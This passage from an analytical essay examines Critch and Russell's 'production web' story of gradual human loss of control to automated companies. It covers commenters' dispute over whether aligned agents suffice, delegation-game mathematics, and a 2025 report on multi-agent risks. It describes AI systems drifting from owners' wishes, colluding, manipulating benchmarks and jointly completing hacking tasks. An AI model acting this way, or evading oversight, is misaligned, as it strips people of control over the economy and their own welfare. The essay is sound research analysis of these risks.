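Diffusion of responsibility does not replace the idea of a robust agent-agnostic process (RAAP), because a process can lack a culprit without being robust. The flash crash had no single culprit, but people were able to reverse the damage afterwards. A process can also be robust when everyone knows who is responsible. The 2021 post includes stories of a "flash war", in which two countries each promise all-out retaliation against any attack and a false alarm kills everyone. Critch treated this kind of deterrence as a RAAP, but it would probably fall under state weaponization in the 2023 tree, because governments built the systems.

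For the general idea behind Type 1, Critch and Russell cite a 2019 article by Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe on risks that arise from the structure of a situation. Critch had praised the article in 2021 but remarked that it paid little attention to the control loops that keep harmful processes going. The taxonomy he co-wrote also pays little attention to these loops.

### The four steps and the comparisons

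After the story, Critch and Russell reduce it to four steps:

1. AI technology spreads while it is useful to the people who adopt it.
2. People gradually hand control to AI systems, because competition rewards institutions that (a) work faster through internal automation and (b) close deals faster by preferring partners that are also fully automated.
3. People can't agree on when, or by how much, to slow down or stop.
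4. Once the companies form a closed loop, neither production nor consumption gives them a reason to protect human well-being, and eventually they do harm.

This is the clearest statement of the argument in either text. Its best addition is the preference for automated partners, which the 2021 version only implied. That preference explains why automated companies would come to trade mainly with one another rather than with human-run customers and suppliers.

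The paper doesn't model this preference, but a made-up example shows how it could work. Suppose a human-run company needs ten days for its side of a deal, an automated company needs one, and the deal closes when the slower side is ready. A company that automates then saves nine days on each deal with an automated partner and nothing on the rest. If it meets partners at random, it saves an average of 0.9 days per deal when 10% of them are automated and 7.2 days when 80% are.

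The reward for automating therefore grows as others automate, and automated companies do best by seeking each other out. If real markets work this way, faster deals would give the first companies little reason to automate, so something else, such as lower labour costs, would have to start the process. A rule that no deal may close in under ten days would also remove the speed advantage, provided that companies couldn't escape the rule by moving abroad. Economists could test the underlying assumption by checking whether automated buyers pass over slower suppliers that offer the same price and quality.

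The other steps are harder to test. Useful technology spreads so often that seeing it spread would hardly distinguish a future production web from any other successful invention. Testing for a failure to agree on a slowdown requires a threshold, such as the share of the world economy that would have to join for the slowdown to work. The final step predicts harm from a claim about incentives, but the harm doesn't follow. A company with no commercial reason to protect people may still obey laws or its owners' instructions, or may not need anything that people need.

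Several comparisons come before the story and support different parts of it. One is with algal blooms, which live on sunlight and materials from the sea, without human involvement. Critch and Russell say only that blooms sometimes produce toxins that harm swimmers and sea life. The comparison shows that a self-sustaining system can hurt people without intending to, but not that such systems usually do.

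Some colonies that began as dependants of a home country became independent enough to revolt. This makes it plausible that something people create could stop needing them. But colonists had grievances and chose to rebel, while the companies in the story just carry on with their business.

Critch and Russell use the fossil fuel industry as an example for readers who find it odd that something as diffuse as an industry could threaten the world. People built the industry and now find it very hard to shut down or even regulate, partly because oil companies have interfered with regulation in many countries. Critch and Russell say much the same of tobacco. This is the best real evidence for the failure to agree in the story, although oil companies resist regulation on purpose, while the story's regulators mostly can't understand what the companies are doing. Oil companies also still need customers,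 so we can learn little from their history about companies in a closed loop.

The last comparison is with ants that feed on acacia trees, lose the ability to digest anything else and end up protecting the trees. It illustrates how dependence can make giving up a harmful partner too damaging, which fits the new ending with its threat of famine. However, it misrepresents the closed loop, because the tree benefits from its ants, whereas the companies in the story have no use for people. None of the comparisons relates to the preference for automated partners, which is the most original part of the analysis.

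### A food and drug agency for algorithms

The first remedy Critch and Russell suggest is new norms of behaviour to steer agents away from patterns that are harmful only in combination, though they don't propose any particular norm. Most of their discussion concerns regulation, with the US Food and Drug Administration as the model. It classifies and tests food and medicines, and relies on strict rules about the records that shops and pharmacies keep. Their example is lead in food. The amount in any one meal may be too small to notice, but over years it damages people's mental health, and if enough people are affected, institutions suffer as well.

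Lead in food is a fitting example of a harm that builds up slowly, as the production web's does, but an inspector can find lead in the food itself. The production web's products are cheap and good, and the danger lies in how the companies trade. Critch and Russell recognise this difficulty and say that auditing single companies won't be enough. They say one or more institutions will eventually have to monitor how computing and communications systems interact around the world. They leave open whether the public, governments, an international organisation or a professional body should see the results. They also warn that laws such as Europe's data protection regulation may determine only where harmful algorithms run, unless more places adopt them.

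The numerical thresholds in this part of the paper come from Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, who told a US Senate committee in April 2023 that companies should report computing clusters of more than 1,000 AI chips, training runs of more than 10²⁷ bit operations and models with more than 100 billion parameters. These figures measure the size of individual projects, so a production web of many medium-sized companies could stay below all of them. A giant model that only predicts the weather could exceed them without bringing a closed production loop any nearer.

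Critch and Russell end the discussion of Type 1 with three problems. The regulatory problem is to govern algorithms as strictly as food and drugs. The oversight problem is to monitor what they call the algorithmic economy, including whether humanity can still shut it down or redirect it and whether self-contained production webs are developing. The technical problem is to create a discipline that can describe the social setting in which algorithms operate. This discipline would draw on control theory, operations research, economics, law and political theory. As a starting point, they suggest something like UML, a standard language for diagrams of computer systems, and imagine the production web as one part of a diagram of the world economy.

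The oversight problem comes closest to something a researcher could work on, but the paper doesn't say what people monitoring production webs should measure or at what level they should raise the alarm. It also drops the two research aims from 2021 that dealt directly with competition, which were to design better mechanisms and to find a tolerable level of competitive pressure. Its remedies would let people watch the process and perhaps stop it, but would leave the incentives behind it mostly unchanged.

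Other technical ideas in the paper would suit the production web better. Under Type 2, Critch and Russell suggest that a system should act more cautiously the more copies of it are running. A program can give one person a pleasant walk by sending them to Central Park for lunch, but the park would be terribly crowded if a million copies did the same. Management software that has spread through almost every industry is an obvious candidate for this rule. Under Type 4, they call for systems whose decisions company staff can understand and explain to outsiders. Auditors in the story lack such explanations.

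Under Type 3, Critch and Russell discuss delegation, in which people hand tasks to AI systems. Even for a single system, they suggest a game with at least four players: the system, its creators, its users and some representation of the rest of society. The production web story is largely about what happens when nobody represents the rest of society. With many systems, each may undo the others' work, as in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Critch and Russell say a good formalism for many people served by many systems will eventually be necessary, but they don't develop one or connect it with Story 1b.

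Their example of a project for doctoral students shows that they could be much more specific. Bob plays a video game without knowing its goal. Alice, far away, knows the goal but can't touch the controls. She can write her own messages to Bob or choose among ones suggested by an AI mediator called Medi. The team's result is Bob's score minus a penalty for the messages Alice writes herself, so Medi makes progress if its suggestions become useful enough to replace them. The project is a concrete research problem, but it appears in the section on war, as a first step towards tools for negotiating treaties.

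By the same standard, Story 1b is an adaptation. Critch and Russell rewrote the plot, built a category of risk around it and divided it into steps that others could study, but gave no measure or threshold for any of them. In their conclusion, they repeat that nobody may be to blame for this kind of harm and call for a mix of technical, social and legal solutions, but they don't propose a first experiment.

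### How the category travelled without the story

Many people probably know the taxonomy only through a database. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collected 777 risks from existing classifications in 43 documents and sorted them under a common scheme. The database's public page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, now gives a total of more than 1,700 risks from 74 documents. Critch and Russell's paper is first on the list of documents, but in November 2025 it was not among the twenty most cited, the last of which had 122 citations.

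The compilers used Type 1, "diffusion of responsibility", as an example of a broad category that doesn't map onto narrow ones such as noisy training data. Because of this mismatch, they built two schemes instead of one. The causal scheme records who or what causes a risk, whether intentionally, and at what stage. The domain scheme sorts risks by the kind of hazard or harm and now has 24 subdomains.

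The causal scheme lets coders attribute a risk to humans, to AI or to "other", which includes ambiguous cases. Slattery and colleagues list human and AI causes for Critch and Russell's paper, but not "other". The paper's category for risks where nobody in particular is accountable was therefore attributed to humans or AI, if it was coded at all. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme simplifies a reality in which many risks emerge from interactions between people and AI.

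In the domain scheme, the paper falls under four subdomains: weapons and mass harm, competitive dynamics, governance failure, and lack of capability or robustness. In their notes, the compilers link three of these to other parts of the taxonomy, such as terrorism, laboratory leaks and profit-seeking developers who tolerate pollution. Type 1 therefore most likely belongs under the remaining one, governance failure, which covers regulation that can't keep pace with AI and uncertainty about who is liable.

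The paper has no entry under loss of human agency or under multi-agent risks, a subdomain that the compilers added after the first version of the database and that only 7% of the documents cover. The notes on loss of human agency describe organisations that hand control to AI systems to stay competitive. This is very close to the second of Critch and Russell's four steps, but the notes cite a 2022 paper by Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika for it. The note on competitive dynamics keeps the comparison with the fossil fuel industry, but uses it to illustrate developers who put profit first. Critch and Russell had used it to show that people can lose control of an industry they built.

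These labels affect who finds the idea. The MIT AI Risk Initiative used a language model to rate a collection of AI governance documents against the same subdomains. Governance failure was among the subdomains most often covered, and multi-agent risks were among the least often covered. A policymaker is therefore more likely to see Type 1 described as a regulatory gap than as a result of how companies interact.

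Researchers have also cited the categories without the story. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) summarizes Critch and Russell's work in one sentence, which says that the taxonomy is based on accountability and lists its six types. A citation like this counts as uptake of the taxonomy, but it counts as uptake of the production web only if the paper also uses the story or its four steps.

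## Delegation games and the question of whether aligned agents are enough

Several researchers commenting on *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* argued that the production web is an ordinary alignment failure. If each company's software served its shareholders, they said, the companies would not let the shareholders starve. Critch replied that companies with fairly loyal software could still reach that outcome if they failed to bargain with one another. Anyone who wants to model the stories has to choose between these views, because a model of one owner and one machine is enough if the critics are right.

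### The dispute over aligned companies

Alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy pointed out that the management assistants in the stories don't pursue their owners' goals. Paul Christiano, also an alignment researcher, had the same impression and asked Critch to describe the decisions of one aligned chief executive as its company stops benefiting people. An aligned company would automate and trade as fast as its rivals, but Christiano couldn't see where it would use its resources against its shareholders. If food and oxygen ran short, he argued, the company's software should work as hard to secure them as it had to secure electricity for its factories. It should also warn the board, since the ending is terrible for the owners too.

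Critch first answered that alignment comes in degrees, and that it is dangerous to round nearly perfect alignment up to perfect. Multiplying 0.9999 by itself a million times gives practically zero, not 1. This argument assumes that small faults in separate companies multiply rather than stay small, and Critch didn't explain why they would.

In his second, more concrete answer, the automated chief executive at first meets regularly with the board, which corrects its course. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the software to act without them. The software may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board does this because the others do. The company drifts away from what its owners want even though the software follows its instructions throughout.

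Christiano replied that software that keeps its owners content with each decision while drifting away from what they really want is a central example of misalignment. Another commenter suggested that the disagreement depends on how much effort the meetings take. If a small team can correct the software in a couple of days, it was only slightly misaligned, and competition causes most of the harm. If a correction takes a large fraction of the effort that training took, Christiano's description fits better. Companies could measure this effort, so it is one of the few points in the dispute that evidence could settle.

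They also disagreed about how much competition disadvantages companies that show restraint. Critch worried that companies that aim only to acquire more resources will beat companies that also want people to live well. Christiano estimated that if the average saver reinvests 99% and one group reinvests only 95%, the group's share of the world falls by about half while the economy grows 10,000-fold. If growth is proportional to saving, the share falls by only about a third, since 10,000 to the power of −0.04/0.99 is roughly 0.69. A group that gave up so little could afford to keep everyone alive and comfortable. The estimate assumes that nobody seizes the group's property, and Christiano thought that insecure property rights and war were the most obvious ways for such competition to do harm.

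Critch agreed that supporting people would take few resources in the long run, but he expected the damage to come early. He imagined two cultures, A and B, that both want to preserve human values. A ruthless business subculture grows up inside A and makes it more productive, and B copies the subculture to keep up. The production-minded parts of the two cultures then cooperate with each other better than the cultures as a whole do. Christiano asked how this would work. He argued that an American manufacturer that gave its methods away to Chinese manufacturers would lose out to one that sold them, and that selling them would also benefit the United States. Critch suggested that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained, but this doesn't explain why they would cooperate better than their countries. At the end of the exchange, Critch planned to write a new post about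 the confusions it had revealed.

Carl Shulman, who also writes about AI risk, argued that aligning each AI system well with its own user would basically prevent the outcomes in the stories, because governments could intervene. By his figures, the United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China produced over $54 trillion of a world total of over $130 trillion a year. Those governments already regulate companies for reasons far less serious than extinction. Honest AI advisers would warn them of the danger, and they are few enough to reach an agreement. Critch was less confident in governments. He put the chance of a race to the bottom between cultures that ends in extinction this century at 10% or more, and the chance of a single system taking over the world at about 3% at most.

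One commenter offered Shulman a version of Critch's flash war in which governments hand military decisions to AI systems that mostly share their governments' goals but are bad at bargaining. The systems sincerely recommend hair-trigger threats, and a war starts too quickly for anyone to stop it. Shulman doubted that governments would hand over so much to such incompetent systems, and thought an AI in that position should be able to forecast the danger. The example is useful because it separates an AI's goals from its ability to deal with others, a distinction that Critch and Christiano often blurred.

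Christiano published his own failure story, *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, on 7 April 2021, a week after Critch's. He explains that he had written it a few months before, and that Critch's post, which he calls similar in many ways, reminded him to post it. This is documented uptake, but only a mention, because the stories affected when Christiano published and not what he wrote.

Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, compared the two stories. He read Critch as blaming a failure of coordination and Christiano as blaming a failure of alignment, but thought neither story would be very plausible without both failures. Critch agreed, but he and Shah still disagreed about which problem an additional researcher should work on. Shah guessed that technical work on alignment would do more good, while Critch preferred work on bargaining because companies already have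 strong reasons to make their systems do what the companies want. Critch said he would change his mind if the largest technology companies stopped trying to do this. Christiano objected that the companies in Critch's own story are trying and failing.

### From one machine to many

Critch already had terms for this disagreement from ARCHES, his 2020 report with David Krueger, which sorts delegation by the number of humans who delegate and the number of AI systems that act for them. Kosoy, Christiano and Shulman were mostly talking about one human and one system, which the commenters called single-single alignment. The production web involves many humans and many systems. The report influenced the stories, since the 2021 post cites it for a different idea, a type of risk in which unemployment caused by automation is a slippery slope to extinction caused by automation.

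Arnaud Fickinger and colleagues, including Critch and Russell, studied one system serving several people in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020). In an assistance game, a robot serves a person whose preferences it must learn from their behaviour. With several people, each has a reason to exaggerate or mislead so that the robot favours them. A company faces this problem when its shareholders disagree. However, the robot has no rivals, so the game doesn't model competitive pressure, and the paper predates the stories.

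### What a delegation game contains

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) gives a mathematical model of the case with many principals and many agents, using self-driving cars and virtual assistants as examples. In a delegation game D = (S, u, û), S lists what each agent can do, while u and û give the agents' and the principals' payoffs, respectively, for every combination of choices. Each principal has exactly one agent, and only the agents act.

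In Sourbut and colleagues' first example, two cars each choose between an autobahn, worth 6, and a beach road, worth 2. Congestion costs each car 3 if both take the autobahn and 2 if both take the beach road. The maximal welfare, w⋆, is the best average payoff the cars can achieve, which is 4, when they take different routes. The ideal welfare, w₊, is 6, the average if each car could have the autobahn to itself. Each car does better on the autobahn whatever the other does, so two selfish cars both take it and get 3 each. The passengers are the principals, and their payoffs may differ from the cars', for example if one passenger prefers the scenery.

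The quantity that matters most is welfare regret, the gap between the best average payoff the principals could reach and the one they get. Sourbut and colleagues explain it with four measures, each running from 0 to 1:

| Measure | What it compares | Value of 1 | Value of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual alignment (IA) | An agent's preferences and its principal's | Identical preferences | Opposite preferences |
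| Individual capability (IC) | An agent's choice and the other choices open to it | The best reply to what the others do | The worst reply |
| Collective alignment (CA) | The agents' preferences and their common welfare | All agents want the same | The agents' preferences cancel out |
| Collective capability (CC) | The agents' average payoff and what they would get without cooperating | As close to the best average as their individual skill allows | No better than the worst equilibrium |

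To measure individual alignment (IA), they first shift and rescale all payoffs so that units, such as dollars or cents, make no difference. They then calculate IA = 1 − m/2, where m is the distance between the principal's and the agent's rescaled payoffs. Opposite preferences are a distance of 2 apart, so their alignment is 0.

Individual capability is the share of the available range that an agent secures. For example, if an agent could get anything from 2 to 10, given what the others are doing, and gets 8, its capability is 6/8, or 0.75. An agent can score 1 while pursuing something its principal hates. The score is also the same whether an agent falls short because it lacks computing power or because it reasons badly.

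Sourbut and colleagues measure collective alignment by comparing each agent with an imaginary one that cares only about the welfare of the whole group, giving more weight to agents with stronger preferences. Their measure of collective capability builds on the price of anarchy, which compares the best possible outcome with the worst equilibrium that selfish players might reach. Let w⋆ be the average payoff in the best possible outcome, w₀ the average in the worst equilibrium of perfectly skilled agents, and wε the average in the worst equilibrium of agents who make mistakes of size ε, where ε = 1 − IC. Agents with a collective capability of CC then get an average payoff of at least wε + CC × (w⋆ − w₀). They can achieve this through promises, norms, institutions or any other means.

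Sourbut and colleagues prove that the four measures can take any combination of values. Agents could be mostly loyal but bad at bargaining, as in the commenter's flash war. They could also be disloyal but cooperate very well with each other, which would be worse for their principals than if they got in each other's way.

### Loyal agents with one bad equilibrium

Lemma 2 is the result closest to the dispute under the post. It shows that in some two-player, two-action games with only one equilibrium, the principals lose almost everything they could lose even though every agent is perfectly aligned with its principal and perfectly capable. The regret, as a share of the range from the worst payoffs to the ideal ones, can be arbitrarily close to 1.

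As an invented example, suppose that two agents each score 99 for their principals if both hold back and 1 if both push ahead. If only one pushes ahead, it scores 100 and the other scores 0. Pushing ahead always gains an agent exactly 1 point, whatever the other does, so both do it. Each principal ends up with 1 instead of 99, a loss of 98 on a scale from 0 to 100.

The same thing can happen to two firms that decide whether to keep people in control of their business or automate fully. The illustration below isn't from Sourbut and colleagues. It reuses the payoffs of Conitzer and Oesterheld's Prisoner's Dilemma. The first number in each cell is firm A's payoff:

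| | Firm B keeps control | Firm B automates |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A keeps control | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Firm A automates | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each firm's software chooses whether to automate, and its payoffs are exactly those of the firm's owners. Automating brings a firm 4 instead of 3 if its rival keeps control, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival automates. Both firms therefore automate, and the owners get 1 each. The best possible average is 3, so the regret is 2. Better alignment between the software and the owners would not reduce this regret, because they are already perfectly aligned.

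Having agents that want nearly the same things as each other doesn't help much. In the single-equilibrium games of Lemma 4, collective alignment approaches 1 as the number of possible actions grows, but the principals still lose almost the whole range. Conitzer and Oesterheld's undercutting game works the same way. If its quality levels ran from 0 to 1,000 instead of 0 to 7, the agents would lose 1,000 points out of a range of 1,003.

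These results refute the claim that faithful agents are enough by themselves, which the Cooperative AI Foundation's 2025 report on multi-agent risks also rejects. But Critch's critics had not made that claim in its strongest form. In the comments, Kosoy listed wasteful interaction between aligned systems as a reason for more research, and Christiano agreed that an aligned system isn't automatically good at bargaining. They argued that a company following its owners' wishes would have noticed the approaching disaster and tried to do something about it. In the two-firm game, the software can only choose between two actions.

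### The bound on regret, term by term

Theorem 1 turns the measures into an upper limit on the principals' regret. For n principals, the regret is at most

(4K/n) Σ m̂ᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + r*[(w₀ − wε) + (1 − CC)(w⋆ − w₀)] + R.

The first term accounts for misaligned agents. m̂ᵢ is the strength of principal i's preferences, so a misaligned agent does more damage if its principal cares more about the outcome. K is a constant that converts the distance between two sets of preferences into the largest possible disagreement about any one outcome. The factor of 4 appears because the agent may misjudge both the best outcome and the actual one, and each error can be as large as 2K(1 − IAᵢ).

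The bracketed term covers all the losses that arise among the agents themselves. It follows by subtraction from the definition of collective capability. Its first part, w₀ − wε, is the loss from individual mistakes. The second, (1 − CC)(w⋆ − w₀), is the part of the gap between the worst equilibrium and the best outcome that the agents fail to close by cooperating. The factor r* is an exchange rate between the agents' payoffs and the principals'.

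R is a remainder for cases where the exchange rate differs from pair to pair. It can be set to zero if all the rates are equal or all the agents want the same thing.

For the two firms, the first term is zero because the software shares its owners' payoffs. The loss from mistakes is zero because the software replies perfectly, and R is zero because every exchange rate is 1. That leaves 2 × (1 − CC). If the firms can't cooperate at all, the limit is 2, which equals their actual regret. If CC is 0.5, the owners are guaranteed an average of at least 2, so the regret is at most 1. But the theorem limits only the average loss, and an average of 2 may mean that one firm has kept control and gets 0 while its rival has automated and gets 4.

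The firms' collective alignment is low, about 0.11 in the version of the measure that Sourbut and colleagues use in their experiments. Even so, a collective capability of 1 would bring both firms to 3, the best average available. Low collective alignment rules out the ideal of 4 each, because the firms can't both be the only one to automate. Sourbut and colleagues write that solving all four problems is in general necessary and sufficient for good outcomes, but for these two firms solving three is enough unless "good" means ideal.

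Proposition 3 states that even perfect alignment, capability and cooperation among agents may not produce the best average outcome for their principals. They only guarantee an outcome where no principal could gain without another losing. Suppose that one plan gives two principals 5 each and another gives them 7 and 0. If the first agent counts every unit as 10, the first plan is worth 50 + 5 = 55 to the agents and the second 70 + 0 = 70. The agents choose the second, although it lowers the principals' average from 5 to 3.5. Both agents are still perfectly aligned, since each ranks the plans as its principal does. A web of cooperating companies could likewise favour the owners whose software assigns the largest values to their gains.

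Sourbut and colleagues also show that small mistakes can be ruinous when agents interact. For any size of error, however small, there is a game in which perfect agents reach the ideal outcome and slightly imperfect ones risk almost the worst (Lemma 5). This is the closest the paper comes to Critch's point about multiplying 0.9999 by itself, although the lemma concerns skill and Critch was talking about alignment. In many games, mistakes do much less harm. If every near-equilibrium lies close to a true one, the loss from mistakes stays in proportion to that distance. How much harm small mistakes would do in markets full of automated firms is an empirical question, and we would learn more about Critch's argument from answering it than from the arithmetic.

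In terms of the bound, Christiano expected most of the loss to come from the first term, while Critch expected the failure to cooperate to matter more. The theorem doesn't show who is right, because the values would have to come from real companies. It also adds the terms together, so removing one leaves the others in place, whereas Shah thought the story needed both failures at once. Delegation games fix alignment from the start. A model in which competition steadily lowers alignment, as it does when boards cancel their meetings with the software, would be closer to what Shah and Critch agreed on.

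### Whether capable agents would learn to cooperate

Kosoy's best argument was about collective capability. People with aligned systems can ask them to design cooperative ones. Even uncooperative systems have a reason to make themselves cooperative if they think there is a small chance that others will too. Collective capability would then rise by itself once the first two measures were high. Sourbut and colleagues don't address this argument. They prove that high individual capability and low collective capability can exist together, but they don't show how often this happens or how long it lasts.

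In a footnote, Sourbut and colleagues come close to Kosoy's position. They write that defecting is the only sensible action in a true Prisoner's Dilemma, and that agents with better cooperative skills would not be facing a true one. The two firms, for example, could escape theirs if they signed an enforceable contract or expected to meet again often enough. Sourbut and colleagues count such an escape as collective capability and leave the agents' original payoffs unchanged, because they want to keep skill at cooperation separate from similarity of preferences.

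Critch, Dennis and Russell studied one possible escape in *Cooperative and Uncooperative Institution Designs* (2022), where institutions can read each other's rules before they act. Their results, applied to the two firms, show that good intentions can be a poor guide to the outcome. If each firm's software automates unless it can prove that the rival will keep control, both firms keep control, even though the rule sounds hostile. The more generous-sounding rule, keeping control unless the software can prove that the rival will automate, leads both firms to automate.

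The explanation is a theorem by the logician Martin Löb, which is roughly that if a system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove the statement. For the suspicious pair, the statement is "both firms keep control". If it were provable, each program would find the proof and keep control, which would make the statement true. By Löb's theorem, the statement is therefore provable, so the programs find the proof and the owners get 3 each. For the generous pair, the same reasoning applies to "both firms automate", and the owners get 1 each. In both cases, the programs need enough time to search for the proofs.

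This weakens Kosoy's expectation but doesn't refute it. Capable designers would learn which kind of program to choose, but they could easily get it wrong at first. The companies in Critch's stories could hardly use this method, because nobody could prove much about such opaque software. In 2019, before the stories, Critch had already published on agents that read each other's code, so his name on this paper isn't evidence that the stories led to it.

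### Experiments on random games

Sourbut and colleagues tested their bounds on games with random payoffs. They varied one measure at a time and held the other three at 0.9. At each step they generated 25 games with about ten possible outcomes each, worked out which outcomes the four measures allowed, and recorded the principals' average payoff over those outcomes. The principals did better as each measure rose. Alignment mattered more than capability, which Sourbut and colleagues attributed to how easy it is to coordinate in small games. Low collective alignment limited the principals' payoff even when the other measures were high.

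Further runs used up to 1,000 outcomes and fixed the other measures at values from 0 to 1. The overall pattern persisted, though the bounds became looser in larger games and at lower values of the fixed measures. The bound can also be loose in the two-firm game. If the software's alignment fell to 0.9 and nothing else changed, the bound would rise from 2 to about 3.3, although these owners can never lose more than 2.

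The researchers calculated which outcomes fit a given set of measures and had no AI systems play the games, so the experiments check the mathematics but don't show how software behaves. Random payoffs are also a poor model of a market. In a production web, the reward for automating depends on how many others have automated, and random payoffs lack this pattern. Christiano therefore could not use the stronger effect of alignment in these games as evidence for his side of the dispute.

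The second set of experiments is more relevant to monitoring real companies. Sourbut and colleagues tested how well an observer could estimate the measures from a sample of outcomes and payoffs, using 100 random games of each of several sizes, the largest with 10,000 outcomes. Alignment was far easier to estimate than capability. An observer can estimate alignment by comparing the payoffs of principals and agents, without knowing how hard anyone tried, but estimating capability requires knowing which other outcomes were possible.

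If an observer only sees the two firms both automate, the average payoff they observe is 1 every time. Sourbut and colleagues estimate the highest possible collective capability by dividing the lowest observed average by the highest. Here that is 1/1, so the observer can't rule out perfect cooperation between two firms that don't cooperate at all. The observer could also misread restraint, because software that keeps control while its rival does the same has chosen the worse of its two replies and would score 0 for individual capability if judged on that choice alone. For these estimates, Sourbut and colleagues therefore assume that the observer sees the agents acting alone as well as together. Regulators in the production web stories can't see the companies acting alone, and they can't read the records either.

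Researchers could test this with real software by giving language models the two-firm game, or a longer one with prices and suppliers, and making each model's reward equal to its owner's earnings. They could then measure how far the average rises above 1 when the models may talk, sign contracts or inspect each other's instructions. It would support Kosoy's view if more capable models reliably got close to 3 without any special training in cooperation, and Critch's if they stayed near 1.

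### What the model leaves out

Delegation games leave out people who have no agent acting for them. If the principals are the companies' boards, the agents could reach the best possible average outcome for the boards while everyone else loses farmland and drinking water. One could extend the model by giving every outsider an agent with only one available action. Outsiders' losses would then count in the average, though nobody would be acting to prevent them. This would at least make it possible to tell whether cooperation between the companies helps or harms the rest of the population. Critch was worried about such harm when he gave multi-agent research a low score in 2020.

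The model also leaves out change over time, because all the agents choose once and then the game ends. No firm enters, fails or copies a more successful rival, so there is no selection pressure. Like Conitzer and Oesterheld's game, the model has a fixed list of players and can't show a robust agent-agnostic process. In the two-firm example, firm A might keep control out of principle and receive 0. In the story, firm A would then go bankrupt and an automated firm would take its place, but the model doesn't include either event.

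The principals also can't act, a limit that Sourbut and colleagues concede and suggest removing in future work. This matters a great deal for the production web, because the boards make the fatal decisions in that story and a delegation game begins after they have handed over everything. The two-firm example gets around this by letting the software decide whether people stay in control, which is a strange decision to leave to software. Economists such as John Vickers have studied strategic delegation, in which owners choose their agents based partly on what they expect rival owners to do. Sourbut and colleagues mention this research but don't pursue it, although it may be the better starting point for the story.

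They also suggest relaxing the assumption that each principal has a single agent of its own. A company has many shareholders, and many companies may run copies of the same management software. If one developer supplied the software to both firms in the example, each copy could predict that the other would decide as it does, and so might keep control. Shared software might also help the companies collude against everyone else.

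### Whether the model came from the stories

The paper's main list of references includes *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, cited for the problem of cooperation between agents, but not the 2021 post, ARCHES or the 2023 taxonomy. Critch co-wrote one work on the list, a chapter on aligning advanced machine learning systems, but Sourbut and colleagues cite it as an example of research on a single principal and a single agent. They also cite Christiano for the distinction between what an agent wants and how capable it is. The acknowledgements thank Clifton and Conitzer, who wrote two of the field's agendas. Hammond went on to lead the Foundation's 2025 report.

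These links place the paper firmly in cooperative AI, but none connects it to the production web. Sourbut and colleagues solved a problem that Critch had described and gave it exact definitions that his post lacks. If the paper had come from the stories, it would be graded here as a formal model of one step, the failure of loyal agents to agree on restraint. Without a citation or a statement from its authors, it doesn't count as uptake.

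## The Cooperative AI Foundation's 2025 report on multi-agent risks

Hammond, who co-wrote the paper on delegation games, also led *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a much broader study of what can go wrong when AI agents interact. It was published in February 2025 and has 44 authors, including Clifton, Conitzer, Oesterheld and three people who co-wrote *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*. It is the closest thing the field has to a joint statement about danger, although, according to a note on the title page, not every author endorses every claim. Unlike the delegation games paper, it cites Critch's work on catastrophes that involve many AI systems.

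### Three failure modes and seven risk factors

Hammond and colleagues first ask whether people want the agents to cooperate. If people do, and the agents all have the same goal, the failure is miscoordination, as when two oncoming drivers both want to avoid a crash but one keeps left and the other keeps right. If the agents' goals differ but overlap, the failure is conflict. They use this word broadly, for any outcome in which one agent could be made better off without making another worse off. By this definition, two companies that both automate and both regret it are in conflict.

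If people want the agents to compete, the failure is collusion. The report's example is German petrol stations, many of which adopted adaptive pricing software from 2017. Their margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors, and by 9% across all markets with any competition.

The production web doesn't fit neatly under any one of these headings. The boards' failure to slow down together is a conflict. Later, the companies cooperate too well, trading with one another and neglecting everybody else, which is closer to collusion. But the usual sign of collusion is high prices, and the companies in the story sell cheaply. An investigator who watched profit margins, as researchers did in Germany, would see nothing wrong.

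Any of the three failures can arise through seven risk factors:

| Risk factor | What it means | An example from the report |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Some agents know things that others don't | A trading program learns to manipulate a financial benchmark |
| Network effects | Small changes in a network alter how the whole group behaves | News articles lose accuracy as AI models rewrite them |
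| Selection pressures | Training, users and developers favour some traits over others | Agents that must beat their rivals may become spiteful |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents adapt to one another and set off runaway loops | The flash crash of 2010 |
| Commitment and trust | Agents can't make believable promises, or can make believable threats | The Soviet "Dead Hand" system for automatic nuclear retaliation |
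| Emergent agency | A group has abilities or goals that none of its members has | Narrow chemistry tools together design a dangerous compound |
| Multi-agent security | Groups of agents open up new kinds of attack | A strong, safe model and a weak, unsafe one together complete a hacking task |

The authors stress that the list isn't exhaustive and that the factors overlap. In a talk on an early draft, Hammond counted problems with training data as an eighth factor. The published version instead includes bad habits that models learn from human data in the "selection pressures" factor.

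### A modest scale by design

Hammond and colleagues use six rules to set the report's scope. They look for the mechanisms behind each risk, concentrate on advanced agents and take a mainly technical view. They leave out any risk that a single AI system would pose in much the same way. Where possible, they rely on real events, earlier research or new experiments rather than "merely hypothetical speculation". They also try to make "relatively narrow proposals for future research" so that others can easily contribute.

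The rule about single systems excludes the alignment problem, so the production web falls outside the report's scope if Christiano was right that the companies' software fails to serve its owners. The story fits only on Critch's reading, in which software that serves its owners fairly well still leads to disaster because the companies can't bargain.

The preference for real evidence is harder to satisfy because most of these dynamics have not emerged yet, as the Cooperative AI Foundation acknowledged in its 19 February 2025 announcement, *New Report*. The authors therefore mostly use small or partial examples, and three of their thirteen case studies are their own experiments.

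In one of these, Hammond and colleagues trained two copies of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model from 2022, one on American driving rules and the other on Indian ones. The American rules required drivers to pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the Indian rules required them to pull over to the left. Another model, GPT-4 Vision, described simulated scenes of an ambulance coming up from behind on a two-lane road. Each driver model then chose a move, such as changing to the right lane or keeping its speed. The moves clashed and blocked the ambulance in 31 of 40 runs, compared with 2 of 40 for two models without this training.

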